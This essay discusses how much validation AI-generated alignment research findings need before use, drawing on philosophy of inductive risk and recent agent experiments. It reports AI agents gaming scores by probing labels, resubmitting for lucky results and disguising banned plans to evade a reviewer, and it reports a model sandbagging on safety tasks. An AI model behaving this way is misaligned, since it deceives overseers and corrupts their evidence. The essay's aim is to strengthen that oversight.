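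A bad result is only sometimes stronger evidence than a good one. Kaur compares a clean run of 520 prompts with a run that contains one failure. Suppose the model being tested is either unsafe or a safer one that does harm half as often. If the unsafe model does harm on 0.01% of prompts, a clean run lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by less than 3%, while one failure nearly doubles them. But if the unsafe model does harm on 1% of prompts, it would fail about five times in 520 and the safer model two or three times, so a single failure is evidence that the model is the safer one. The two results are equally strong evidence when the unsafe model's rate is about 0.13%. The case for acting on weak warnings therefore rests on the unequal losses, and only sometimes on the strength of the evidence.

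AI companies already act on uncertain warnings about what their models can do. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, called ASL-3, because it could not rule out that the model needed them, although it had not determined that it did. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the relevant threshold. This is a good form of caution because the company could reverse it.

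A more recent case involved more disruption. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after a few days of internal results and some expert assessments, it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. The company expanded its testing and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that further evidence had led it to place the model at that level. OpenAI says that meeting its higher security standards "has incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

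The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models is the clearest example of the disruption a disputed warning can cause. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. After the US government learned of the researchers' findings, it imposed export controls on both models on June 12. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone and didn't restore general access to Fable 5 until July 1.

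Anthropic then tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. It trained a new filter anyway, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. This account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in calling the problem minor. If the account is right, running the same prompts on older models would have been an easy check with a large effect on the decision.

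People raised these three warnings, which were about capability and misuse rather than alignment, but a laboratory could still draw some rules from them. Precautions based on an unvalidated warning should be reversible and should end on a set date unless a check supports the warning. Their extent should depend on how bad the problem would be if it were real. Anthropic proposes scoring each method of bypassing safeguards by how much capability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Nobody seems to have proposed a similar scale for alignment warnings.

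Reviewers should also judge a warning by what people will do because of it. A warning such as "The deception monitor raises too many false alarms" might lead people to switch off a safeguard, so it should meet the same standard as a reassurance.

### Rudner and Jeffrey on accepting a hypothesis

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that how strong the evidence for a hypothesis needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, he wrote, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. We should want much more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concluded that scientists make ethical judgements as part of doing science.

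He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone had consciously asked the question.

Richard Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require such judgements, but thought this was a reason for scientists not to accept hypotheses at all. He used the example of a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus, which a doctor wants to give to children and a vet wants to give to pet monkeys (*Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, 1956). The same evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so a scientist who accepts or rejects the claim that the vaccine is safe would give either the doctor or the vet the wrong answer. Applying the strictest standard to every use doesn't solve the problem, because it gives the wrong answer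 for the less demanding uses.

According to Jeffrey, the scientist can either report a probability and let the doctor and the vet each decide, or make a separate decision for each use. He preferred the first option.

Rudner had anticipated this. He argued that a scientist who reports that the probability is *p* has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, and so has made the same kind of judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses of any kind, including those about probabilities. He granted that Rudner's objection was serious, and that his own view needed a satisfactory theory of probability, which he couldn't supply.

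The dispute continues under the name "argument from inductive risk". Henschen examines this argument in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk*, using Jeffrey's vaccine example. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.

A tier scheme takes from Rudner the idea that the standard of evidence should depend on how serious an error would be, and from Jeffrey the idea that each use needs its own standard and its own decision. The scheme can use both ideas without settling what a scientist's job is.

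### Why not put a probability on every finding?

Jeffrey's other option would be simpler. Each finding would come with a probability that it is true, and anyone who wanted to use it would put the number into the formula along with their own gains and losses. This has real advantages. Tiers treat an unreplicated finding that is almost certainly true in the same way as an unreplicated finding that is probably junk. They also create artificial cliffs, where a slightly larger loss suddenly requires another check. And the laboratory will need a probability in the end, because an overall safety assessment is one, and Bowkis and colleagues say that it should be calibrated. (An estimate is calibrated if, for example, events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time.)

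High-stakes decisions depend on small differences in probability that nobody can judge. In the release example, a finding with a 0.05% chance of being false is good enough but one with a 0.5% chance isn't, and no reviewer can tell these apart by reading a paper. Calibration also needs a record of past estimates and how they turned out, and no such record exists for claims about whether powerful models are scheming.

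If a low number is all a team needs for a release, people will also have an incentive to find reasons for one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) raises this concern about limits on the estimated risk from AI, and adds that such risks are extremely hard to estimate. It recommends using the estimates to help set capability thresholds and to inform decisions without determining them, and giving the estimates a larger role later if they improve. People would also need to agree on how high a probability is tolerable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers mostly use their frameworks to judge whether each separate risk is acceptable, and that the frameworks often don't address the total risk.

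The best argument for tiers is that an outsider can check whether another team replicated a result much more easily than whether "0.05%" was an honest estimate. Tiers still depend on implicit probabilities, because someone has to decide that two checks are enough for one use and not for another. But people can make that decision before they know which finding they would like to use.

Reviewers could combine the two approaches by using rough probabilities to choose which findings to check first, or to demand more checks than the tier requires. They shouldn't use the probabilities to waive a check the tier requires.

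### When nobody knows the error rate

The formulas depend on *p*, the chance of error, and nobody knows its value for a new kind of research. A team may not need a precise value, because it can work out how large *p* would have to be to change the decision. For choosing tomorrow's experiment, a five-day check is never justified, because it could save at most two days. For the release, a perfect check is worth doing if *p* is anywhere between 0.005% and 95%. Measured failure rates would be most useful for decisions with middling stakes, such as the longer study, where the check is worth doing once *p* passes 5%.

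Not knowing how good the checks are is a bigger problem than not knowing *p*. If *p* were 60% instead of 30%, the release would need four checks instead of three. But if each check missed half of the false findings instead of a tenth, the release would need ten.

Laboratories can partly measure this. Kaur recommends a "positive control": running a test on a model known to have the problem and counting how often it finds the problem. Testers also need to know how often the test flags a model without the problem. Suppose a campaign of attacks succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign is then as informative as about 4,400 clean answers on a benchmark for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. If the campaign succeeds against 90% of both, testers learn nothing from a failure.

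A laboratory could test its reviewers by planting false findings in their queue and counting how many they catch. This would work best for research with a clear measure of success, like that of Chen and colleagues. For problems such as getting a model to reveal what it knows, nobody can be sure that the planted errors resemble the real ones.

The minimax rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed, is one way to decide without *p*. You choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Jeffrey objected that this treats nature as an opponent who wants you to lose. He allowed that extreme caution is sometimes right, but said that nobody had explained when. If you always followed the rule, you couldn't run even tomorrow's experiment, because it might waste two days and ignoring the finding wastes none.

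Alignment research partly answers Jeffrey's question. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, agents' errors tend to be the ones reviewers miss, and a scheming model really would be an opponent. Planning for errors that are unusually likely to get past the checks therefore makes sense for a release decision, but much less sense for exploration, where errors do little harm.

### Uses that nobody foresees

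The loss also depends on how people use a finding, and a team can't list every future use. Jeffrey argued that scientific laws bear on so many decisions that no single number could describe the loss from being wrong about them. A finding about how training affects honesty may be similar. Someone might use it to pick an experiment this week, and someone else might use it in a safety case next year.

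A finding should get a new review whenever someone proposes a new use for it. Permission for the earlier use doesn't carry over, but the evidence does. A replication done for a longer study still counts when the training team asks to use the same finding, so the team needs only the additional checks.

This works only if people ask, and many people who depend on a finding in a shared tool or a widely read summary won't know that there is anything to review. The last reliable chance to check the finding is therefore when someone decides whether to put it there, and *L* should include the losses of everyone who is likely to use it. A mistake that wastes two days of one researcher's time wastes 100 days if fifty researchers build on it, which by the earlier arithmetic is well above the loss that justifies a check.

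## What unvalidated findings contribute to exploration

In the lowest tier, a team can use an unchecked finding only to choose what to study next. An agent proposes an idea and tries it on a small model or a short benchmark. The team or the agent compares the result with earlier ones and uses the next round of experiments to study whatever scored best. The team can use this ranking without believing it, as long as it beats picking ideas at random by enough to justify running the tests.

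Agents can also test an idea by reasoning about it before running experiments. Kulkarni (2026), in *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II*, built an agent that tries to prove an algorithm works before writing any code, so it can drop bad ideas early. The agent also found a three-item counterexample to a result published by other researchers. Few alignment ideas can be tested this cleanly, so agents mostly rank them by a score.

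### Nine agents working on one score

The best-documented case is the weak-to-strong supervision experiment by Wen and colleagues. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The experiment simulates this on a small scale by training a model with 4 billion parameters on labels from a weaker model with 0.5 billion. The weak model labels each example, for instance by picking the better of two chat replies, and gets some wrong. The goal is for the strong model to end up better than the weak one.

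The score is called the "performance gap recovered". Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if trained on correct labels. A method that brings the strong model to 75% recovers three quarters of the gap, so it scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and the best scored 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked in parallel for five days. After 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 in computing and model fees, their best method scored 0.97. The comparison favours the agents, who put in more hours and were free to invent new methods, but the difference is still large.

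Each agent began with a different vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data, because agents without one soon converged on similar ideas. The agents shared findings and code on a forum and could send predictions to a server for scoring as often as they liked. If an idea depended on an untested assumption, an agent would often test the assumption with a quick experiment and run full training only if it held.

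Some successful methods came from directions the researchers had expected to fail. One "alien" method, which scored 0.75, keeps the half of the training examples whose labels best fit how the strong model already groups similar text. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the experiment, suggests that agents may not need a good researcher's sense of which ideas are promising if they can test enough ideas cheaply.

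The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, which made the teacher unnecessary. On coding questions, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Others changed one prediction at a time and watched the score to work out the correct labels. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped them only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified these entries, but other tricks may have gone unnoticed.

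### The agents' methods on new problems

The agents had developed their methods on chat data, so the researchers next tried the two best on mathematics and coding. The top method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on coding. It relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code. The researchers couldn't change either method, but they could adjust its settings for the new data, so these scores may be slightly too high.

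They then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the infrastructure Anthropic uses to train its real products. The method raised the score by half a point, which is within the noise. The full report by Wen and colleagues identifies it as a method that had scored 0.78, not the one that had scored 0.97, so how the 0.97 method would have done on Sonnet 4 is unknown. Anthropic, however, describes the method it tried as the agents' most effective, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the winning method's effect vanished.

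The researchers note that they tried only one idea, which depended on measuring how strongly Sonnet 4 preferred one reply to another. They measured this in the simplest possible way, by making the model answer "A" or "B" in a single token, and the signal was too weak to correct many labels. Letting the model reason first might have worked better. They suspect the fault was theirs rather than a basic limit of the approach. But they also say that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with, and that the resulting methods fail where those peculiarities are missing.

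This outcome is reasonable for the lowest tier, because the team lost only one trial by acting on the unvalidated score. The same score would have been poor evidence that Anthropic now knew how to supervise stronger models.

### Why the best of many attempts scores too well

Suppose agents produce 100 equally good methods, and a model trained with any of them answers 70% of questions correctly in the long run. On a test of 100 questions, each model will usually score between 65 and 75, depending on luck. If the luck is independent from one model to the next, the best of the 100 will score about 81 on average. That model will score about 70 on 100 new questions.

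Now suppose one method really is better, at 75%. It comes first only about one time in ten, because any of the 99 others can get lucky, but it makes the top ten about 40% of the time. A team exploring with a noisy test should therefore shortlist the top methods and retest them on new questions, rather than keep only the winner.

Agents make the problem worse when they use earlier scores to design the next method, since they gradually fit their work to the particular test questions. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that allowing unlimited scoring in effect turned their test set into data for choosing methods. In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model with different random seeds, kept the copy that happened to score best, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process.

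Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, measured how much damage such errors do. They had a language model improve a program that predicts the type of tree cover on a piece of land. In each of 200 rounds, the model proposed up to eight changes, tested them on the same 2,000 examples and kept the best one if it raised the score. Over 30 runs, 75 of the changes it kept, or nearly 20%, brought no improvement on a large set of fresh examples.

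Even so, the final program was 7.04 percentage points more accurate than the first. The researchers' own method, which shows the model only whether a change was accepted and requires stronger evidence as the search goes on, accepted no bad changes and gained 7.02 points. The bad changes therefore did almost no harm to the search for a better program. But anyone who read the log as a list of findings about what improves the program would have been wrong about one change in five.

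A good result can also come from a particular program rather than from the idea behind it. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had agents write several programs for each idea, chose the best idea and kept its best program. In two set-ups, the chosen programs improved accuracy by 0.48 and 0.80 points on a separate test. When agents wrote new programs from the same ideas, the gains were only 0.10 and 0.35 points. A few tasks accounted for most of this difference, which was tiny on the typical task. Still, a laboratory needs less evidence to reuse an agent's code than to claim that the agent's method works.

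### Open-ended questions

Agents struggle more when there is no score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables receives unfamiliar data. The agent had six days for each question, with $3,000 in model fees and extra money for computing. The papers' authors then graded the results.

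They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas. The problem was mostly the testing. Each agent started with its most ambitious hypothesis, tried it on a small, hand-picked or artificial dataset, and dropped it when the test failed. It then did the same with the next idea and ended up with its weakest.

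In the study of tables, the agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and never changed course in the remaining 110 hours. It wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agents' AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, but the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

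Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. The agents also had to produce a paper, which may have made them more likely to write up negative results. However, a rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software failed in much the same way, and the researchers published the reviews and most of the logs so that others can judge.

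Even these rejected papers were somewhat useful for exploration. The researchers who ran the original studies found a few minor results interesting, such as a sign that training a model only on the style of misaligned answers doesn't make it misbehave more widely. A researcher could reasonably follow that up. The claim that no detector can exist is more dangerous, because a colleague who believed it would stop looking for one. It wouldn't meet the tier 2 standard, which the rule given earlier requires of any claim that is the only reason for abandoning a line of research.

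### How often AI-written research is wrong

*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports on the largest set of AI-written papers with human reviews. The system wrote 166 papers on AI, 13 of them on safety and alignment, for about $186,000. Volunteers with access to the code and logs reviewed 140 papers and reported integrity problems in 39 (28%). The problems they looked for included made-up citations, results that nobody could verify and methods that differed from the code. Sixteen papers met the threshold for acceptance at a conference, but 14 of those had only one reviewer. Of the 95 papers with at least two reviewers, two met it. The company that built the system also ran the reviews, but it had little reason to want these results.

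Error rates in smaller studies depend on what is counted. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a study in which four of seven AI-written manuscripts contained incorrect or invented numbers. It also cites a test in which agents failed or produced flawed work in 34% of 231 runs, but the test's designers had deliberately given the agents a reason to cheat. In an audit of 75 papers, *ScientistOne* (2026) found that up to 21% of the references from some systems didn't exist.

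*Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that about four in five of the unsupported numbers in a hand-checked sample were taken from the wrong experiment, measure or run in the agent's own files rather than invented. A reader of the paper could not notice this. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites another study in which auditors who saw only the manuscript judged whether the research was sound with 54% accuracy, hardly better than chance. Their accuracy was 82% when they also had the records of the work. A laboratory should therefore keep an agent's logs even for work it regards as disposable.

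Human research isn't a high standard either. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that large projects replicated 36% of the results they tested in psychology and 61% in experimental economics. One researcher tried to rebuild 255 machine-learning papers from their text and succeeded with 63.5%. But these figures measure how often results could be reproduced, not how often papers have integrity problems. A paper's main claim may be right even if the paper contains a made-up citation, or wrong even if it has no visible faults.

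Nobody seems to have measured what share of AI-generated alignment findings replicate. The 30% chance of error in the earlier examples is still an assumption, and it is close to the 28% from FARS only by coincidence.

### Exploratory and confirmatory studies

Biologists who test drugs on animals face a similar problem, since most drugs that look promising in animals fail in people. Kimmelman, Mogil and Dirnagl (2014), in *Distinguishing between Exploratory and Confirmatory Preclinical Research Will Improve Translation*, argue that animal research serves two different purposes, so it would be a mistake to require larger samples and stricter methods for all of it, as many critics want.

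Exploratory studies search a huge number of possibilities for promising ideas. They use small, flexible experiments, and researchers can change their hypotheses as they go. Sensitivity, the ability to catch ideas that work, matters most. Confirmatory studies test whether a particular treatment is good enough to try on people. Researchers state the hypothesis and fix the design in advance, and they use enough animals to make a chance result unlikely. For these studies, it is more important to have high specificity, which means rejecting ideas that don't work.

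An exploratory programme can be useful even if most of its findings are false. Suppose agents propose 1,000 training methods, of which 10 work. A quick test correctly passes 9 of the 10 and wrongly passes 5% of the other 990, or about 50. Only 9 of the 59 methods on the resulting shortlist work, so most of the programme's findings are false. But at five researcher-days per method, checking the shortlist takes 295 researcher-days, compared with 5,000 for all 1,000 methods.

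Kimmelman and colleagues want researchers to declare in advance whether a study is exploratory or confirmatory, and regulators to require a confirmatory study before any trial on patients. Biologists have since developed the idea, and *Strengthening translational preclinical research through confirmatory multi-laboratory studies* describes confirmatory studies as a decisive step before clinical trials. The tier scheme likewise separates exploration from release decisions.

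Declaring a plan in advance isn't enough to make a study confirmatory. Each mini-paper in the experiment by Chen and colleagues had its plan fixed before any training. But if a team runs 150 such studies and reports the best, that result has still benefited from luck, so it needs a new test that wasn't used to select it.

The comparison with biology has the same weakness as the one with drug regulation. A larger and stricter test of an alignment method rules out luck, but it usually measures another proxy, so it remains doubtful whether the proxy tracks alignment.

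### What false leads cost

People call exploration low-stakes because the next experiment will expose a mistake. That label is roughly right for computing costs. An agent-hour cost Wen and colleagues $22, and a complete paper cost Tang and colleagues about $1,120.

People's time is more expensive. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid human researchers, the $1,120 cost of one of these papers buys seven and a half hours. Spending more than about a day reading the paper and rerunning its code therefore costs more than the paper did. In the example with 1,000 methods, confirming the shortlist takes about 33 researcher-days for each method that works. A laboratory that lets agents add to the shortlist faster than people can check it will waste researchers' time, its scarcest resource, even though each false lead costs little to produce. It could avoid this by limiting how many leads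 people check each week and having agents retest the candidates on fresh data until the number left is within that limit.

### Good ideas that nobody tries again

Researchers usually don't retest a good idea that fails its first test, whereas a false lead that passes gets tested again. Suppose the quick test in the example catches only 5 of the 10 working methods instead of 9. The shortlist shrinks from 59 to 55, so the researchers' workload looks almost the same, and they have no sign that they have lost nearly half of the useful results.

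This can happen in several ways. An agent may test an idea on too little data, as in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. The test model may be too small. Wen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, mostly failed on their small models, but they think it might work on more capable ones. A run can also fail for a trivial reason, such as a badly chosen setting. A search guided only by scores may then drop the whole direction, while an agent that reads the training logs can find the fault and try again.

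Being too strict has the same effect. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, a standard statistical correction for making many comparisons prevented every false acceptance but let the program improve by only 2.35 points, a third of what the careless search achieved. With 10,000 test examples instead of 2,000, the program improved by 6.90 points, so the correction was too strict only for the smaller test set. Ning and colleagues found a similar trade-off with a rule that keeps the original program unless a new idea clearly beats it. The rule halved the number of harmful choices, but on 17% to 28% of tasks it rejected an idea that would have helped.

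These results support asking for no validation in the lowest tier. They also suggest that a laboratory should measure how many good ideas it loses. It could slip methods already known to work into the agents' queue and count how many the quick test rejects. This would be more efficient than retesting dropped ideas at random, which reveals little when good ones are rare. In the example, only one dropped method in 189 works. Agents should also record why they dropped an idea, so that another agent doesn't read "failed on a 4-billion-parameter model" as "doesn't work". The direction of a research programme and the evidence that later reaches a safety case both depend on such notes.

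### Using agents that nobody trusts

Some people argue that a laboratory can delegate exploration even to an agent that might be working against it, provided that the task has a numerical score. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) gives examples that include making a model harder to jailbreak and finding a hidden flaw that someone has deliberately trained into a model. If the laboratory runs the test itself, it can tell whether a method raises the score without having to trust the agent.

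This argument is good, and it explains why Wen and colleagues could use their agents' methods without trusting their explanations. But it depends on a score that the agent can't tamper with, and those agents found several tricks that the researchers hadn't foreseen. The score also doesn't measure properties that the test leaves out. For example, an agent could submit a method that makes a model refuse more jailbreaks but also plants a hidden weakness. An untrusted agent's code therefore has to stay in a sandbox, and relying on its method at a higher tier would require examining the method as well as its score.

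An agent can also sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse than it can. frmsaul cites a report from OpenAI that GPT-6 Astra had done this on safety research tasks. The score measures how good the submitted method is, but not whether the agent held back a better one, so a hostile agent could make a promising direction look like a dead end. To check for this, the laboratory can give the same task to a different model or a person and see whether they do much better. This check works less well once no person or trusted model can match the agent.

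Finally, frmsaul accepts that people still have to decide which numbers are worth raising and why, and that some questions are hard to reduce to a number, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Wen and colleagues chose to measure how much of a 4-billion-parameter model's ability a weaker teacher could bring out. People have to judge separately whether raising that number would help them supervise a system much more capable than themselves, and the agents' 800 hours of work didn't test this.

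## Training, measurement and release decisions

Once a finding changes a model that people will use, or the tests they use to judge it, the next experiment may no longer expose a mistake in the finding. The hardest findings to assign to a tier are those that have already passed some checks. The best-documented examples are the fixes that Chen and colleagues' teams of agents produced for ten alignment failures.

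### Ten fixes and their scores

The score for each failure combines three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers took the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, and measured how much of it a method closed. They combined these fractions using the geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. For example, a method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero.

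In the August 2026 version of their report, Chen and colleagues give these results for the winning methods:

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it privately knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
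| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
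| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's stated belief | 26% |

The rows aren't really comparable because they use different benchmarks and, in many cases, different models. For each failure, the researchers also picked the model with the most room to improve, which made a large gain easier to achieve.

Each winning score is the best of many attempts, so the other tests matter more. Each of the ten failures had a benchmark that the agents never saw, and the top method beat the original model on all ten. Some of these hidden benchmarks closely resemble the visible ones. For example, the hidden test for power seeking uses other games from the same collection. The one for prompt injection, however, uses a new setting in which the model uses tools. The researchers also found that optimising for a single benchmark didn't produce a method that generalised.

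They then used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so it was no longer a fully independent test of those methods. Petri, the automated auditing tool, was fully independent because nobody had used it to select anything. On Petri, the chosen methods beat the original models for almost every type of failure and conversation length. This was a real check because the methods could have done worse than the original models. Its main weakness is that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge of methods that another Claude model had invented.

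The test for side effects was much looser. A method failed only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on a capability benchmark fell entirely below the original model's. Chen and colleagues say in their appendix that, at these sample sizes, a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points could pass. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them. The researchers say the test rules out a collapse in capability but doesn't show that capability is unchanged.

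Confidence intervals shrink with the square root of the sample size, so to catch a drop of 3 points instead of 12, the test would need about 16 times as many prompts, or 3,200 instead of 200. The larger test would be worth running before release, since a model that is worse at following instructions may also be worse at following restrictions.

### The comparison with people and the cheating

The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods, giving them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the people worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A human idea that failed the capability test counted as zero, and only four of the seven failures had a human idea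 that passed the test and scored above zero.

Anthropic's summary reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people closed 20%. The first figure averages the agents' best methods over several runs, and the second averages all the human proposals. Anthropic also reports a fairer comparison, in which the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues see these results as support for a division of labour, not as a direct contest. People would choose the benchmarks, agents would search for methods, and people would refine those methods.

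After each run, a monitor read the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning, to look for cheating. It found 39 cases among 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In ten, it built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it disguised a banned plan to get it past the reviewer (some cases involved more than one of these). Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported method.

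The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and the monitor was the same model as the agents. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

In August, the report was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. A later version drops "reliably" and calls the failures "well-characterized". The abstract also changed, and now describes the methods as "largely" preserving capability and the human ideas as "one-shot". The later wording is better because it makes clear that somebody has to know about a failure and build good tests for it before agents can fix it this way. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as cases where their approach has nothing to optimise. A safety case that cited the August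 title would rely on a broader finding than the experiment supports.

### A weaker model trains a stronger one

The ten fixes were for models of 2 to 7 billion parameters that nobody planned to release. In a further test, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The checkpoint had received some initial training on alignment data but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

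Sonnet 5 had to fix all ten failures together, because reducing one can make another worse. It could write new training data but not change the training method, and it was scored with a Petri audit instead of the public benchmarks. The researchers rejected any attempt that significantly worsened one of the failures, made the model better at noticing tests, or made it refuse more harmless requests. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best solution used about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8, after all of Anthropic's alignment training, closes 72% of that gap.

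This is an impressive result for 60 hours of work, but it is further from a finished product than it looks from the two numbers. Petri was an independent test for the small models, but in this experiment Sonnet 5 used it to choose the best of more than 50 attempts. The 65% comes from the same audit, so part of it may be luck or a good fit to that particular audit.

Anthropic calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. But the 2,400 examples targeted only ten measured behaviours, while production training has to address many more. Anthropic notes that the experiment left out political bias, for example. No one tested whether the gains would last if the model then went through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

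### Where research starts to change real systems

Cotton-Barratt divides alignment work into empirical research, conceptual research and direct work on a particular system. The ten small-model experiments are clearly empirical. The Opus 4.8 experiment is harder to classify because Sonnet 5 was training a version of a commercial model, but the aim was to find out whether Sonnet 5 could do it. The experiment would have become direct work if someone had used the 2,400 examples to train a model due for release.

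A laboratory can therefore check an agent's output when it enters the training process of a real model. Cotton-Barratt's examples of direct work include using AI to audit training data and reinforcement-learning environments. These audits can rely on research findings, though most people wouldn't think of them that way. If an agent deletes 4,000 training examples because it thinks they teach the model to cheat, it is acting on a claim about training, and the deletion changes the model just as a new method would. A reviewer could ask for two small models, one trained with the examples and one without, and see which cheats more.

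People chose the ten failures in this experiment and decided how to audit them. Cotton-Barratt considers this kind of conceptual work harder to automate because there is no reliable signal of progress. Starting the agents from human research ideas made no measurable difference to their performance, so people's judgement may add most in choosing what to measure.

Cotton-Barratt also describes a more extreme form of direct work, in which an AI system that is already fairly well aligned reflects on each change to itself and decides whether the change would make it more aligned. The laboratory would then have no separate method to replicate before applying it, and would have to rely mostly on evidence about the system making the decisions, which is the hardest kind to get.

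Sonnet 5's method is much easier to check. Under the tier scheme, putting it into a model that people will use requires an independent replication and a successful prediction on new data from that model. In this case, that would mean:

- **Repeating the training.** Another team trains the same checkpoint on the same examples several times with different random seeds, to see whether 65% is typical.
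- **A fresh audit.** The team predicts the result in advance, then runs new scenarios with a different company's model as auditor and judge. If the score falls to 40%, much of the original gain was specific to the first audit.
- **A test at the end of training.** The team runs the audit again after any later reinforcement learning, because people will use the final model and not the checkpoint.
- **A stricter test for side effects.** This needs larger samples, and should include long tasks with tools and some alignment failures other than the ten.

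Someone could also read all the training data. At a minute each, 2,400 examples would take 40 hours, which is little work for a major model. Tülu 3, an openly published training set that Chen and colleagues use for comparison, has 300,000 preference pairs, which would take 5,000 hours at the same pace. For validation, the shorter reading time is a more important advantage of the small dataset than the computing time it saves.

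If the method passes, the team can reasonably add the examples to its usual training. Replacing the usual training with them would be much riskier, because the model would lose whatever protection that training gives against failures the audit doesn't cover. The evidence so far is much too weak to support replacing it.

### Adding a safeguard without counting it as evidence

An unvalidated method can be a low-stakes extra layer of protection, as long as nobody relaxes another safeguard because of it. Suppose an agent builds a monitor that flags suspicious actions by a model, and nobody has checked how well it works. The laboratory switches it on but leaves it out of the safety case. If the monitor turns out to be useless, the laboratory has lost some computing and the time spent on false alarms.

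Reviewers can easily count an unvalidated monitor as evidence of safety without meaning to. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, including sandboxing and monitoring, and says that the company evaluates at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient. This approach is sensible, but if one layer is an unvalidated monitor, the judgment partly depends on it. Reviewers can avoid this by asking whether the other protections would be sufficient without the monitor.

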